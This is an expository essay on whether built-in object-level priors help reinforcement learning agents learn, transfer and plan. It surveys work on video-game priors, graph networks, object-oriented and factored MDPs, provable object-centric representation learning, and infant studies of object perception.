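# Do Built-in Ideas About Objects Help Reinforcement Learning Agents Generalise and Plan?

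## What an object-level prior is

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. An object-level prior is an assumption, in place before the agent starts a task, that the world consists of persistent things with properties and relations. People seem to make this assumption whenever they play an unfamiliar video game. Many agents do not, and they need far more practice to play as well as people do. Researchers disagree about whether the missing assumption explains this gap and whether designers have to build it in.

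Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) built a small platform game for *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. The player uses the arrow keys to move a figure around several platforms joined by ladders. The screen also shows a key, a door, spikes and an angry pink creature. Touching the creature, landing on the spikes or falling below the lowest platform restarts the game. Taking the key and then reaching the door ends the game and earns the only reward, which is 1. The player gets no instructions, but a person guesses most of this at a glance.

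An agent that learns from the screen receives a grid of numbers, three for each pixel's red, green and blue. A screen of 200 by 200 pixels comes to 120,000 numbers, and nothing marks which of them belong to the key. The full game was too hard for the agents of 2018, but in a simpler one of the same kind, the agent that Dubey and colleagues used reached the goal after about 4 million actions. When they repainted the scene so that ladders and hazards no longer looked like ladders and hazards, people took roughly twice as long, but the agent needed about as many actions as before because it had no expectations about ladders to begin with.

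### How an agent learns and plans

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard description. At each step the environment, here the game, is in some state: where the figure stands, whether it has the key, which way the creature is moving. The agent receives an observation, which may leave part of the state out, as a single still frame leaves out the creature's direction. It then picks an action, and the rule by which it picks is its policy, written π. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward r. The agent's aim is a large return, meaning the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

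G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy. With γ at 0.99, a state 15 steps from a reward of 1 has a value of about 0.86, and one 17 steps away about 0.84, so an agent with accurate values can find the reward by moving to states with higher values. Learning these values is hard because every action earns nothing until the figure first reaches the door with the key, so until then the rewards don't distinguish good moves from bad ones.

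Model-free agents learn a policy, or the values it is based on, directly from experience. They act fast, but what they learn applies only to the reward they trained on. Model-based agents learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next given the current state and an action. They can then plan by using the model to work out the consequences of several courses of action before taking one. If the goal changes from reaching the door to reaching the top platform, the agent can keep the same model and only has to plan again.

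Sample efficiency is how little experience an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Transfer is good performance in situations that differ from training, such as the same game with the spikes moved.

### Inductive bias, and the case of convolution

An agent that has died on spikes in three places might conclude that spikes are deadly, or that those three places are. Both conclusions fit the data. A learner's inductive bias is whatever, other than the data, makes it favour one generalisation over another. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, give the example of fitting a straight line to scattered points, which assumes that a linear process produced them. A bias usually reduces the amount of data a learner needs but makes it less flexible, and a bias that does not match the world can rule out the best answer.

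Convolution is the familiar example in image networks. In a fully connected layer, every pixel has its own weight, so what the network learns about spikes at the left edge doesn't carry over to spikes at the right. A convolutional layer slides one small filter, often 3 by 3 pixels, across the whole image, using the same weights everywhere. This design makes two assumptions that suit natural images well. Battaglia and colleagues call them locality (nearby pixels are more closely related than distant ones) and translation invariance (a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs).

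In a control experiment by Dubey and colleagues, an agent needed nearly twice as many steps when every platform and ladder had a different texture, although hiding the identity of objects had made no significant difference. They attributed this to the agent's convolutional network, which has a built-in bias towards treating things that look alike as if they behave alike. Even an agent that starts "from scratch" therefore has some prior bias. But convolution is not an object-level prior, because a filter can respond to the edge of the key without the network representing the edge and the rest of the key as one object, or the key in this frame as the same key that was in the last.

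### Objects, properties and relations

An object-level prior has three layers, and an agent may have one without the others. The lowest is the assumption that objects exist, meaning that certain pixels belong together, are separate from the background, and remain the same thing from frame to frame. The second is that each object has properties, such as a size, a speed, or being deadly to touch. The third is that objects are related to each other, for example that a key opens a door or a figure is to the left of some spikes. *On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (2020) puts its main division after the lowest layer, between segregation, which is turning raw sensory input into entities, and composition, which is using those entities to build models for inference, prediction and behaviour.

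*Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml et al., 2026) shows why an agent may need the relations between objects as well as a list of their positions, even though the list seems to contain those relations already. In the Atari game *Asterix*, the player collects cauldrons. The player might be at (1, 0) with a cauldron at (1, 5), or at (3, 4) with a cauldron at (3, 9). The player should do the same thing in both cases, because the cauldron is five places to the right, but the inputs are different. Subtracting the player's position from every other position gives (0, 5) for the cauldron both times.

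Over 13 Atari games, this one change raised their agent's human-normalised score from 0.54 to 1.10, where 0 is random play and 1 is a reference human. With absolute positions, the same agent had error-free information about the objects and their properties but still did worse than an agent that learned from pixels, which scored 0.69.

### Four ways in

The most direct way to give an agent the prior is to supply the object data. Derstroff and colleagues use a tool that reads each object's type and position from the game's memory, and they calculate its velocity from the change in position. This tests what an agent can do with object data but not whether it can find the objects itself, which is much of the difficulty outside a simulator.

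The prior can also sit in the architecture, in a network that processes a set of objects. Battaglia and colleagues explain the point with planets. Suppose a network must predict the centre of mass of a solar system from a list of planets. An ordinary network may treat each ordering of the list as a new input, and ten planets have 3,628,800 orderings. The remedy is to apply one function to every planet and then combine the results by a sum or a mean, which come out the same in any order. Predicting how each planet moves requires relations as well:

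x_i′ = f(x_i, Σ_j g(x_i, x_j))

The function g computes the pull of planet j on planet i, and f uses the total pull to compute planet i's next state. The network reuses f for every object and g for every pair. A single scene of four balls, each joined to the others by springs, therefore gives twelve examples of an interaction, and the same network can handle a fifth ball without being changed. This reuse is the core of the graph network. A transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, can do something similar by computing how strongly each item in its input should affect each of the others. Both kinds of network can also relate items that aren't objects, such as patches of an image. Battaglia and colleagues conceded in 2018 that no single method could reliably extract discrete entities from raw sensory data.

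Pretraining is one way to address that problem. Before the agent sees any reward, a network trains on unlabelled images with an objective that favours grouping pixels into objects. For instance, it may learn to rebuild each image from a handful of vectors, called slots, each meant to represent one object. Slot Attention is the best-known method of this kind. In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Yoon, Wu and colleagues (2023) contrast these object-centric representations with a single vector for the whole image and with a grid of vectors, one for each patch, often called dense features. They also note that researchers had mostly judged slots by how well they matched the outlines and properties of objects, and had rarely checked whether slots helped agents act better.

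Finally, an agent may learn about objects from large amounts of general data without being designed to. Keeping track of objects can help a model predict text or video, because text and video are about objects. Irie and Lake (2024), in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, argue that large language models owe part of their success to feedback on sequence prediction across diverse data. Supporters of this approach often cite the "bitter lesson", the argument that general methods with more computing power overtake hand-built knowledge.

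Real systems combine these routes. Yoon and colleagues feed pretrained slots into a transformer, and Derstroff and colleagues feed in objects from game memory, so a good score is seldom evidence for one route alone.

### Built in, or learned beforehand

The word "prior" comes from Bayesian statistics, where it means the probabilities a learner assigns to hypotheses before seeing the data. These probabilities can come from any source, such as an architecture that a designer built them into or earlier tasks that the learner learned them from.

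Meta-learning, which trains a network to learn well, is a concrete example of the second possibility. One popular method looks for initial weights θ from which a single training step of size α, φ_t = θ − α∇L_t(θ), gives a low error L_t across many tasks t. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) likens this to learning a Bayesian prior and notes that the match is exact for at least one approach. The resulting network differs from an untrained one of the same design only in its initial weights, so, as *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, those weights must encode the bias.

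Starting weights learned from earlier tasks can affect a network's accuracy more than its architecture does. In *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025) meta-trained 430 models of four general-purpose types. In one task, the network had to infer a rule about the colour, shape, size and pattern of 16 pictured objects from a few labelled examples. With five examples and random starting weights, accuracy ranged from 63.5% for the simplest architecture to 71.7% for a convolutional one. After meta-learning, it ranged from 82.3% to 85.8%.

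However, all four types failed badly on tasks far from their training. This shows a limit of learned bias, but not that a built-in object prior would have generalised better, since none of the four had one.

Much of the dispute comes from this double meaning. An agent might train on a great deal of internet video and then master the game of the key and the door in minutes. A defender of object-level priors could say that the agent knew about objects before it started the game, and a sceptic could reply that nobody built that knowledge in. Both would be right, because whether knowledge of objects helps is a separate question from whether designers must supply it.

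### The modern debate

The current debate goes back to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016). In it, the cognitive scientists Lake, Ullman and colleagues argued that people learn quickly because they have "start-up software" from infancy, including an intuitive physics of solid, lasting objects. Their test case was the Atari game *Frostbite*, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes.

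The deep Q-network (DQN), the leading agent of the time, was model-free and learned from pixels. After 200 million frames, or about 924 hours of play, it scored less than 10% of what a professional gamer scored after about two hours of practice. Later variants reached 96%, but the one with a published learning curve was still below 3.5% after two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes of expert play and matched or beat the professional's average within 20 minutes.

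This is weak evidence for object priors in particular, because two adults who know what a game is, and that polar bears are dangerous, differ from a DQN in many ways. Lake and colleagues accepted the objection that people come with years of experience, and replied that this was their point. They declined to say whether the start-up software was innate or learned, but doubted that a conventional network could acquire it through larger datasets and more computing power alone. In 2024, Lake and Irie described how meta-learning had overcome several classic weaknesses of neural networks, including difficulty learning from few examples.

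Battaglia and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, treated the question as an engineering problem. They prioritised compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. They argued that a designer should build in the assumption that there are entities and relations and let the network learn the rules that govern them, instead of choosing between hand-engineering and learning everything from data. They acknowledged that cheap data and computing had made it rational to trade sample efficiency for flexibility.

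Lake and colleagues expected three benefits from object knowledge in a game like *Frostbite*, and each needs its own test. One is that the agent should learn from less data, but the result depends on which training data is counted. Bencomo and colleagues cite a network that learned new linguistic rules from 100 examples instead of about 20,000, but only after meta-training, and the comparison may look quite different if the meta-training data is included.

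The agent should also transfer better, needing no retraining when the birds, floes or fish look or behave differently. Fast learning does not guarantee this, since an agent can quickly learn habits that fit only one version of a game.

An agent with an object-level prior should also plan better. Lake and colleagues proposed giving a competent *Frostbite* player new goals, such as getting the lowest possible score or touching every ice floe exactly once. Only the reward changes, so an agent with a sound world model should manage with little or no further practice.

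## Why objects should help in theory

Suppose an agent has to learn what happens next from any arrangement of four objects on a 10 by 10 grid. Each object can be on any of 100 squares, so there are 100⁴, or 100 million, arrangements. If the agent treated each one as a separate case, it would have to see them all before it could predict everything. Thinking in terms of objects helps because it lets the agent treat many arrangements as the same case. Each time the agent does this, it relies on an assumption about the world, and it will learn something false if that assumption is wrong.

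### Counting the cases

Interchangeability is the assumption that it doesn't matter which object is where. Four identical balls can swap places without changing the situation. There are 24 ways to distribute four balls over four squares, so the number of cases falls to about a 24th, or 4.2 million. (The exact figure is 4,421,275 if balls can share a square and 3,921,225 if they can't.)

Now suppose one of the balls is a bomb. An agent that pools its experience of all four will conclude that each ball explodes one time in four, which is wrong for every ball. The usual remedy is to give each object a type and treat only objects of the same type as interchangeable. With three ordinary balls and one bomb, only 6 arrangements merge into one, which leaves about 16.7 million cases.

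Assuming that objects interact in pairs reduces what the agent has to learn by much more. Each of the other objects then affects an object separately, and the total effect is the sum. The agent needs only a rule for two objects, which have 100 × 100 = 10,000 joint positions, and can apply it to every pair in the scene. Battaglia and colleagues' graph network relies on this assumption when it adds up the pull of each planet on the others. Even if all four objects are of different types, the agent needs only 12 such rules, one for each type's effect on each other type, so it has 120,000 cases to learn.

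The assumption fails in the puzzle game Sokoban, where a worker pushes boxes around a warehouse. A pushed box moves unless a wall or another box blocks it. A rule about only the worker and the box therefore can't predict whether the box will move, and a rule about three objects has a million cases.

The last assumption is translation invariance, which convolution also uses. It means that the rule for a pair of objects depends only on the offset between them, wherever they are on the grid. One object can be anywhere from 9 squares to the left of the other to 9 squares to the right, which makes 19 horizontal offsets, and there are also 19 vertical ones. This reduces the number of cases the rule must cover from 10,000 to 19 × 19 = 361.

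Most of this saving depends on assuming in advance that objects interact only in pairs. If all four objects can affect each other jointly, translation invariance only merges whole scenes that are shifted copies of each other. That leaves (10⁴ − 9⁴)², or about 11.8 million, distinct scenes, roughly an eighth of the original number.

Translation invariance fails wherever absolute position matters, for instance on a patch of ice or at the edge of the grid. Derstroff and colleagues accept this risk by using relative coordinates, which subtract the position of one object, the anchor, from the position of each object. This preserves the offset between any two objects, because (p_i − p_a) − (p_j − p_a) = p_i − p_j, but it discards the anchor's position on the screen. They report that this seldom causes problems, since most of their games contain fixed objects that can serve as landmarks. Their method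 also needs an anchor that exists and can be located at every step.

These counts exaggerate the problem for a neural network, which never treats every case as separate. Even a network with no object-level prior will predict nearly identical outcomes for two nearly identical scenes. The counts still show which assumption reduces the number of cases the most, and how much an agent would have to relearn without it.

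### Object-oriented decision processes

Reinforcement learning problems are usually described as Markov decision processes, in terms of states, actions and rewards. This standard description treats each state as a single item with no parts. *An Object-Oriented Representation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Diuk, Cohen and Littman, 2008) extends it by describing each state as a set of objects.

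The main example is Taxi, a standard test problem. On a 5 by 5 grid with internal walls, a taxi has to collect a passenger from one of four marked squares and deliver them to another. The taxi can move north, south, east or west, and it can pick up or drop off the passenger. In an object-oriented Markov decision process, every object belongs to a class, here Taxi, Passenger, Destination or Wall. Each class has attributes, such as the taxi's x and y coordinates or whether the passenger is aboard. Relations are true-or-false tests on two objects, such as whether a wall touches the taxi's north side.

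Each rule links a condition to an effect. For instance, if no wall touches the taxi's north side, the action North adds 1 to the taxi's y-coordinate. The rules apply to classes of objects, so what an agent learns by bumping into one wall holds for all 26. Treating walls as objects also preserves translation invariance, meaning that the rule for moving is the same everywhere. In an ordinary description, a wall is an exception that applies to one particular square, and the agent has to learn each exception separately.

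Diuk and colleagues' learning algorithm, DOORMAX, finds the conditions by elimination. It represents each situation as a string of seven digits, 1 for true and 0 for false. The first four record whether there is a wall to the north, south, east and west. The last three record whether the taxi is on the passenger's square, whether it is at the destination, and whether the passenger is aboard.

Suppose the passenger is aboard and there are walls to the north and west, which gives the string 1001001. The agent tries East, and the taxi's x changes from 2 to 3. East could either add 1 to x or set x to 3. The new square has no wall to the west, so the string is now 1000001. The agent tries East again, and x becomes 4. Only "add 1" fits both observations, because a fixed value would have to be both 3 and 4. The two strings differ only in the fourth digit, so the agent replaces that digit with a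 wildcard, giving 100\*001, and has learned that a wall to the west doesn't affect moving east.

When an action changes nothing, the agent records the string as a case in which that action fails. When it can't yet predict an action's outcome, it assumes the action leads to the highest possible reward, which gives it a reason to try it.

Each digit can become a wildcard only once, which limits how many times the agent can update its model. For one action, one attribute and one kind of effect, Diuk and colleagues proved that the limit is nk + k + 1 updates, where n is the number of digits and k is the largest number of different effects. With seven digits and one effect, the limit is nine updates, however large the grid is. But the limit doesn't count actions that change nothing. If a door opens only when 20 switches are in the right position, an agent may have to try up to about a million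 settings before it sees the door move.

Diuk and colleagues compared DOORMAX with Factored Rmax, an algorithm that explores in the same way but represents the world as a list of variables. They gave Factored Rmax the dependencies between these variables. The table shows how many steps of experience each agent needed to learn the best policy from six test positions, averaged over 100 runs.

| | 5 × 5 grid | 10 × 10 grid | Increase |
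|---|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 500 | 7,200 | 14.4 times |
| Steps, Factored Rmax | 1,676 | 19,866 | 11.9 times |
| Steps, DOORMAX | 529 | 821 | 1.6 times |
| Time per step, Factored Rmax | 44 ms | 307 ms | 7.0 times |
| Time per step, DOORMAX | 14 ms | 294 ms | 21.2 times |

Factored Rmax needed much more experience than DOORMAX because walls make the result of moving east or west depend on both coordinates. It had to learn those moves separately for each of the 25 squares in the smaller grid and each of the 100 in the larger one, while DOORMAX learned them once for all squares.

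The result is strong evidence that the right object description reduces the experience an agent needs, but the designers supplied that description. Movement in Taxi depends on exactly the touch relations they chose, and a different domain needs different relations. The proofs also require a deterministic environment. Although DOORMAX needed less experience, it spent 21 times as long computing each step on the larger grid.

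The same algorithm also learned the first screen of the Atari game *Pitfall*, in which a man has to get past a hole and a rolling log. A simple program picked out the objects by their colour. After 494 actions, the agent had learned the best route, which takes 94 actions.

Rules about classes can fail to distinguish between objects of the same class. In Sokoban, "a box touches a wall" is true if any box does, so with two boxes on the screen it doesn't tell the agent whether the box in front of the worker is free to move. *Zero-Shot Transfer with Deictic Object-Oriented Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Marom and Rosman, 2018) instead uses deictic references, which pick out an object from the standpoint of another, as in "the box next to the worker". It showed that this framework can efficiently learn a wider range of tasks. In Taxi and Sokoban, the agent could apply what it had learned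 about the effects of actions to new tasks without further training.

### How much experience a known structure saves

For worlds that involve chance, the clearest guarantee concerns factored Markov decision processes, in which the state is a list of variables and the next value of each variable depends on only a few of the others. Osband and Van Roy (2014), in *Near-optimal Reinforcement Learning in Factored MDPs*, give the example of a production line in which each machine affects only its direct neighbours. If the line has ten machines with ten possible conditions each, it has 10 billion states. But what happens to each machine depends on at most three machines, itself and its neighbours, which together have at most 1,000 joint conditions.

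Osband and Van Roy measure learning by regret, the reward that an agent misses compared with an optimal controller. An algorithm meant to work for every decision process will, on some of them, have a regret of at least about √(SAT), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of steps. If the agent knows in advance which variables depend on which, Osband and Van Roy proved that it can keep its regret down to about

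τ m √(J K T)

Here m is the number of variables, K the number of values each can take, and τ the length of an episode. J is K^ζ, where ζ is the number of variables that influence any one variable. The total number of states, which can be as high as K^m, no longer appears.

In posterior sampling, one of the two algorithms, the agent starts each episode by drawing a model at random from those it considers possible, in proportion to their probability. It works out the best policy for that model, follows it until the episode ends, and then updates the probabilities.

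If the four objects on the grid all move independently, the guarantee is a large improvement. Ignoring constants, logarithms and episode length, the general lower bound has a factor of √(10⁸) = 10,000 where the factored bound has 4 × 100 = 400. The time needed to bring the average loss per step below a given level grows with the square of these factors, so it is about 100 million units in the general case and 160,000 in the factored case.

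If the objects can collide, most of this advantage disappears. The list of influences is fixed in advance, so the list for an object that might bump into any of the others must include them all, and J is again 100⁴. The theorem therefore suits machines in a line better than characters in a video game. A game has a different kind of local structure, in which an object at any moment responds only to whatever is next to it. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, call this context-specific structure. In their factory example, one cell might receive parts from any other cell, but while the order is for cylindrical parts, only the cells with a lathe matter. Osband and Van Roy's bound doesn't use this kind of structure. It also doesn't use the assumption that two machines of the same type obey the same rule, which produced much of DOORMAX's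 saving.

### A small model can still be hard to plan with

Osband and Van Roy assume the agent has a planner that can find a nearly optimal policy for any factored model, but they acknowledge that such a planner may take exponential time. A good object model therefore reduces the experience an agent needs without necessarily making it easy to decide what to do.

Guestrin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a system administrator who looks after a ring of computers. Each computer is either working or broken, and the administrator earns money for every working machine but can reboot only one at a time. The model uses only four probabilities, which are the same for every machine. A working machine with a working neighbour has a 0.95 probability of still working at the next step. If the neighbour is broken, the probability falls to 0.475. The other two probabilities cover machines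 that are already broken.

But to choose well, the administrator has to know the value of each state, meaning the long-run income expected from it. One broken machine endangers its neighbour at the next step, the neighbour's neighbour at the step after that, and eventually the whole ring. The urgency of rebooting one machine therefore depends on the condition of all the others. Forty machines have about a trillion joint states. Guestrin and colleagues stress that even in trivial cases, the value function is not guaranteed to break down into small parts as the model does.

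In *A Note on the Representational Incompatibility of Function Approximation and Factored Dynamics*, Allender, Arora and colleagues (2002) proved that the obstacle can be more than a lack of computing time. They constructed factored decision processes whose best policies and value functions have no compact description in any standard parametric form, so an agent could not store them even if it were given them.

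*On Representation Complexity of Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Huang and Russell, 2024) gives a related result about circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations. For a broad class of decision processes, a small circuit with a fixed number of layers can compute the transitions and rewards, but a circuit with a fixed number of layers has to be exponentially large to compute the optimal value of each action. This is a limited argument for learning a model instead of learning values directly, because a network with more layers might not need to be so large, and an agent that has only the model still has to compute action values when it acts.

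Even if an agent on the grid knows all 361 cases of the pairwise rule, choosing among five actions at each step gives it 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, possible action sequences when it looks ten steps ahead.

These are worst cases, and many practical problems are easier. Guestrin and colleagues approximate the value of a state as a weighted sum of small functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. In the ring, one such function might depend only on whether machine 7 is working. They calculated the weights without listing every state, and solved problems with more than 10⁴⁰ states. Their method works well when the true value function is close to such a sum, but they couldn't guarantee in advance that it would be. Planning with objects relies on a similar assumption, that only a few interactions will matter for the decision at hand.

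### When a learner can find the objects by itself

So far, the agent has been given its objects. An agent that starts from pixels has to find them, and many descriptions fit the same images equally well. Suppose a network has two slots for describing pictures of a key and a door. It could use one slot for the key and one for the door, or put half of the key and half of the door in each. It can rebuild every picture perfectly either way, so training on more unlabelled pictures won't make it choose the first description. Something other than the data has to favour that choice.

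Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations*, worked out a set of assumptions that is sufficient. They suppose that an unknown function f produces each image x from the true properties of the K objects in it:

x = f(z₁, …, z_K)

Each z_k is a short list of numbers describing object k, such as its position, size and colour. The function must be smooth and reversible, so that the image fully determines these properties. It must also be compositional, meaning that each pixel depends on at most one object.

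The remaining assumption, irreducibility, ensures that each z_k describes one object and not two. However one divides an object's pixels into two groups A and B, the groups must share some information. Formally,

rank(J_{A∪B}) < rank(J_A) + rank(J_B)

where J_A records how the pixels in A respond to small changes in the object's properties, and its rank is the number of independent ways in which they can change. Take a key that can only slide horizontally and vertically. Each half of it can change in two ways, but so can the whole key, and 2 is less than 2 + 2. For a key and a door that move separately, the total is 4, so the two together don't count as one object.

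Suppose a network rebuilds every image perfectly, obeys the rule of one slot per pixel, and has exactly as many numbers available as the true description needs. Then, by the theorem, each slot will contain everything about one object and nothing about any other, though the slots may come in a different order and the properties may be in different units. The proof depends on the limited storage, because a network that split the key between two slots would have to record the key's position twice, and it has no room for the second copy.

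The theorem doesn't require objects to be statistically independent. Cups usually appear on tables, so a method that looked for independence might merge the two, but under the theorem they remain separate. The conditions on the image are more restrictive. No two objects may affect the same pixel, but they do on translucent and reflective surfaces and along the edge where one object partly hides another. Slot-based networks also usually have more storage than the theorem allows. When Brady, Zimmermann and colleagues tested three of them on pictures of simple shapes, the slots appeared to hold some information about objects other than their own.

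Finding the objects in familiar scenes doesn't guarantee that a network will find them in new combinations. Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, asked when it will. Their training data must include every possible state of each object, but it may leave out most of the combinations. On the grid, 100 scenes are enough to show each of the four objects once on every square, although there are 100 million joint positions. (The theorem itself deals with continuous properties, and the training scenes must form a region without gaps.)

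Two conditions then carry the network from the familiar combinations to the rest. The first concerns the decoder, the half of the network that turns slots back into an image. It has to be additive, drawing a separate picture φ_k for each slot and summing them:

f̂(z) = φ₁(z₁) + … + φ_K(z_K)

A decoder that has learned to draw the key correctly will draw it correctly whatever else is in the scene. However, the encoder, which turns images into slots, may still produce the wrong slots for a combination it has never seen. The other condition addresses this by training the encoder on new combinations. The network mixes slots from two training images, draws the result, and adjusts the encoder until it recovers the mixed slots. Wiedemer and colleagues proved that a network that meets both conditions identifies the objects in every combination. Standard Slot Attention meets neither condition, and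 it did worse on new combinations in their tests.

An additive decoder can't represent a shadow or a reflection that depends on two objects at once. Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, relaxed this restriction. They assume only that parts of one object interact in more complex ways than parts of different objects do. Half a car can't move without the other half, whereas a cylinder reflected in a shiny cube changes the cube's appearance but leaves it a cube. They measure complexity by derivatives. At the lowest level, two objects never affect the same pixel. At the next, they may both affect it, but neither changes how the pixel responds to the other:

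∂²f / ∂z_i ∂z_j = 0

They proved both kinds of result, for finding objects and for recombining them, up to one level beyond this, and conjectured that the pattern continues at higher levels.

Without labels, a model needs some bias towards objects, but their work also suggests that this bias can come from the training objective rather than the architecture. They trained a transformer with a penalty on interactions between slots and a limit on how much information it could store. On synthetic images, it separated objects about as well as Slot Attention, whose architecture is designed more explicitly around objects.

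None of these theorems involves actions or rewards. An agent whose slots satisfied all of them would represent where the spikes were and what they looked like, but would still have to learn that spikes are deadly.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert proved in a general form in the 1990s, explains why every one of these guarantees needs assumptions about the world. For example, an agent might have to predict whether two objects on the grid will bounce off each other. The answer is yes or no for each of 10,000 pairs of positions, so there are 2^10,000 possible worlds. If the agent has seen the answers for 9,000 pairs, then for any pair it hasn't seen, the answer is yes in exactly half of the worlds that fit its experience. Averaged over all those worlds, every method of guessing the unseen answers is right half the time.

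Only 2^361 of the 2^10,000 worlds are translation-invariant. An agent that assumes translation invariance learns very fast in those worlds and makes confident mistakes in nearly all the others. The assumption is still useful, because natural environments and video games are not drawn at random from the full list. The biases of general networks also help only in worlds that suit them. The theorem therefore can't show whether an object-level prior is better than the biases of a large general network, because that depends on which worlds the agent will meet.

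Liquids fit the prior badly. Water has no fixed parts, two puddles can merge, and half a puddle can drain away while the other half stays put, so there may be no stable number of objects. A modeller can sometimes keep the pairwise assumption by treating the water as thousands of particles that follow one rule. But these particles are not the objects a person would see, and the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of particles.

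A crowd consists of persistent objects, but 1,000 people form 499,500 pairs and hide one another from view. For an agent crossing a square, the density and direction of the flow may be more useful than a slot for each person. Tracking individual stones in gravel or blades of grass uses memory and almost never affects a decision. Describing the whole patch, as convolution already does, takes fewer resources and loses little information.

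## How infants and animals come to perceive objects

Theory explains how much experience an assumption about objects can save, but not where a learner gets the assumption. Human infants and newly hatched chicks can help answer that question because both treat the world as made of objects before anyone could explain it to them. According to the core knowledge hypothesis, developed mainly by the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke, humans have early and perhaps innate systems for objects, agents, number and space, and later learning builds on these. Critics reply that infants learn about objects from what they see and do, or that researchers overestimate what infants know when interpreting the experiments.

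The dispute goes back to Jean Piaget, who noticed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. He concluded that a hidden object no longer exists for them. But searching takes two coordinated actions, removing the cloth and then grasping the toy. *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman, 1985) notes that infants only begin to combine actions like this at about nine months, so a younger infant might know where the toy is and still fail to search for it. Researchers therefore turned to looking, which much younger infants do well.

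### What a longer look can show

Infants look less and less at a display they see repeatedly, which psychologists call habituation. If a new display brings their looking time back up, they must have noticed a difference. The violation-of-expectation method also measures looking time. The experimenter shows infants two events, one that obeys a physical rule and one that appears to break it. If infants look longer at the second, the experimenter infers that they expected the rule to hold.

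Paulus (2022), in *Should infant psychology rely on the violation-of-expectation method?*, argues that psychologists should give up the method because it requires more assumptions than simpler looking-time methods about which parts of a busy scene infants attend to and what is new or familiar to them. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, defend the method but accept that a longer look proves little by itself, since infants may be reacting to a more striking movement or pattern in the impossible event. They recommend a control condition that keeps the striking feature but removes the violation. If infants don't look longer in that condition, the feature didn't cause the longer look.

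Even with good controls, looking-time experiments give only a yes-or-no answer. Margoni and colleagues warn that doubling the difference in looking time doesn't mean infants were twice as surprised. The experiments also don't show how infants acquired the expectation. Infants can also pay attention to an odd event for reasons other than surprise at its physics. *Amazed or Amused* (2026) cites evidence that infants smile and laugh at unusual but possible events when people perform them.

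### One rod or two

Kellman and Spelke (1983), in *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects in Infancy*, used habituation to test whether four-month-olds see a partly hidden thing as one object. A black rod moved from side to side behind a wooden block that always covered its middle, so the infant saw only the two ends moving together. Once the infant's looking time had halved, the experimenters removed the block and showed two displays in turn. One was a complete rod, and the other was two shorter rods with a gap where the block had been. Both displays fitted what the infant had seen, but an infant who had perceived one long rod should find the broken rod new.

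Infants looked at the broken rod for 32.2 seconds longer than on the last habituation trial, and at the complete rod for only 0.6 seconds longer. Other infants, who had habituated to a display in which only the top end moved, looked longer at both rods by nearly equal amounts (7.9 and 8.2 seconds).

When the rod stood still, infants showed no preference, although its two ends had the same colour and lined up. Another group noticed when previously visible parts of the rod went missing, so infants were paying attention to it. They also showed no preference with a stationary triangle. But when the top of a rod and an irregular polygon moved together behind the block, infants again looked longer at the version with a gap. College students judged even the stationary rod and triangle to be connected.

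Kellman and Spelke suggested that humans begin life with a notion of objects as things that hold together and move as units, and learn only later that objects also tend to have regular shapes and colours. Brady and colleagues' theorem relies on a similar assumption, called irreducibility, under which the two halves of a sliding key count as one object because neither can move without the other.

Later experiments made the rule more precise. Kellman, Gleitman and Spelke (1987) found that the object itself has to move, not just its image in the infant's eye. Smith et al. (2003) found that the alignment of the visible edges matters after all, since infants did not clearly perceive a moving rod with misaligned ends as one object. Common motion is a strong cue at four months, but it isn't the only one.

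### Hidden objects and Spelke's principles

Baillargeon and colleagues tested whether infants remember an object they can no longer see. Infants of about five and a half months first habituated to a screen that swung back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge. The experimenters then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the rising screen hid the box, stopped against it after 120 degrees and swung back. In the impossible event, the screen swung through the full 180 degrees, as though the box had vanished, then swung back to reveal the box in its original place.

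The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though it showed the full swing they already knew. A simple preference for new movements would have made them look longer at the possible event. To be surprised by the impossible one, they had to represent the hidden box and expect one solid thing to stop another.

Baillargeon (1987), in *Object Permanence in 3 1/2- and 4 1/2-Month-Old Infants*, repeated the test with younger infants. At four and a half months, they looked at the impossible event for an average of 29.2 seconds and at the possible one for 17.7. Without a box, they looked at the long swing for 15.1 seconds and at the short one for 16.2, so the long swing wasn't more interesting in itself. At three and a half months, there was no overall difference, and only the infants who had habituated quickly looked longer at the impossible event. Baillargeon noticed this split after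 the fact, so it was weak evidence on its own, but a second experiment with 24 more infants gave the same result.

Spelke's account of such findings relies on three principles. Cohesion means that an object stays connected and moves as a whole. Spelke and colleagues reported it in infants of about three months in *Gestalt relations and object perception* (1993). Continuity means that an object can't get from one place to another without passing through the space between. Aguiar and Baillargeon (1999) found that infants of two and a half months look longer when a toy disappears behind one screen and comes out from behind another without crossing the gap.

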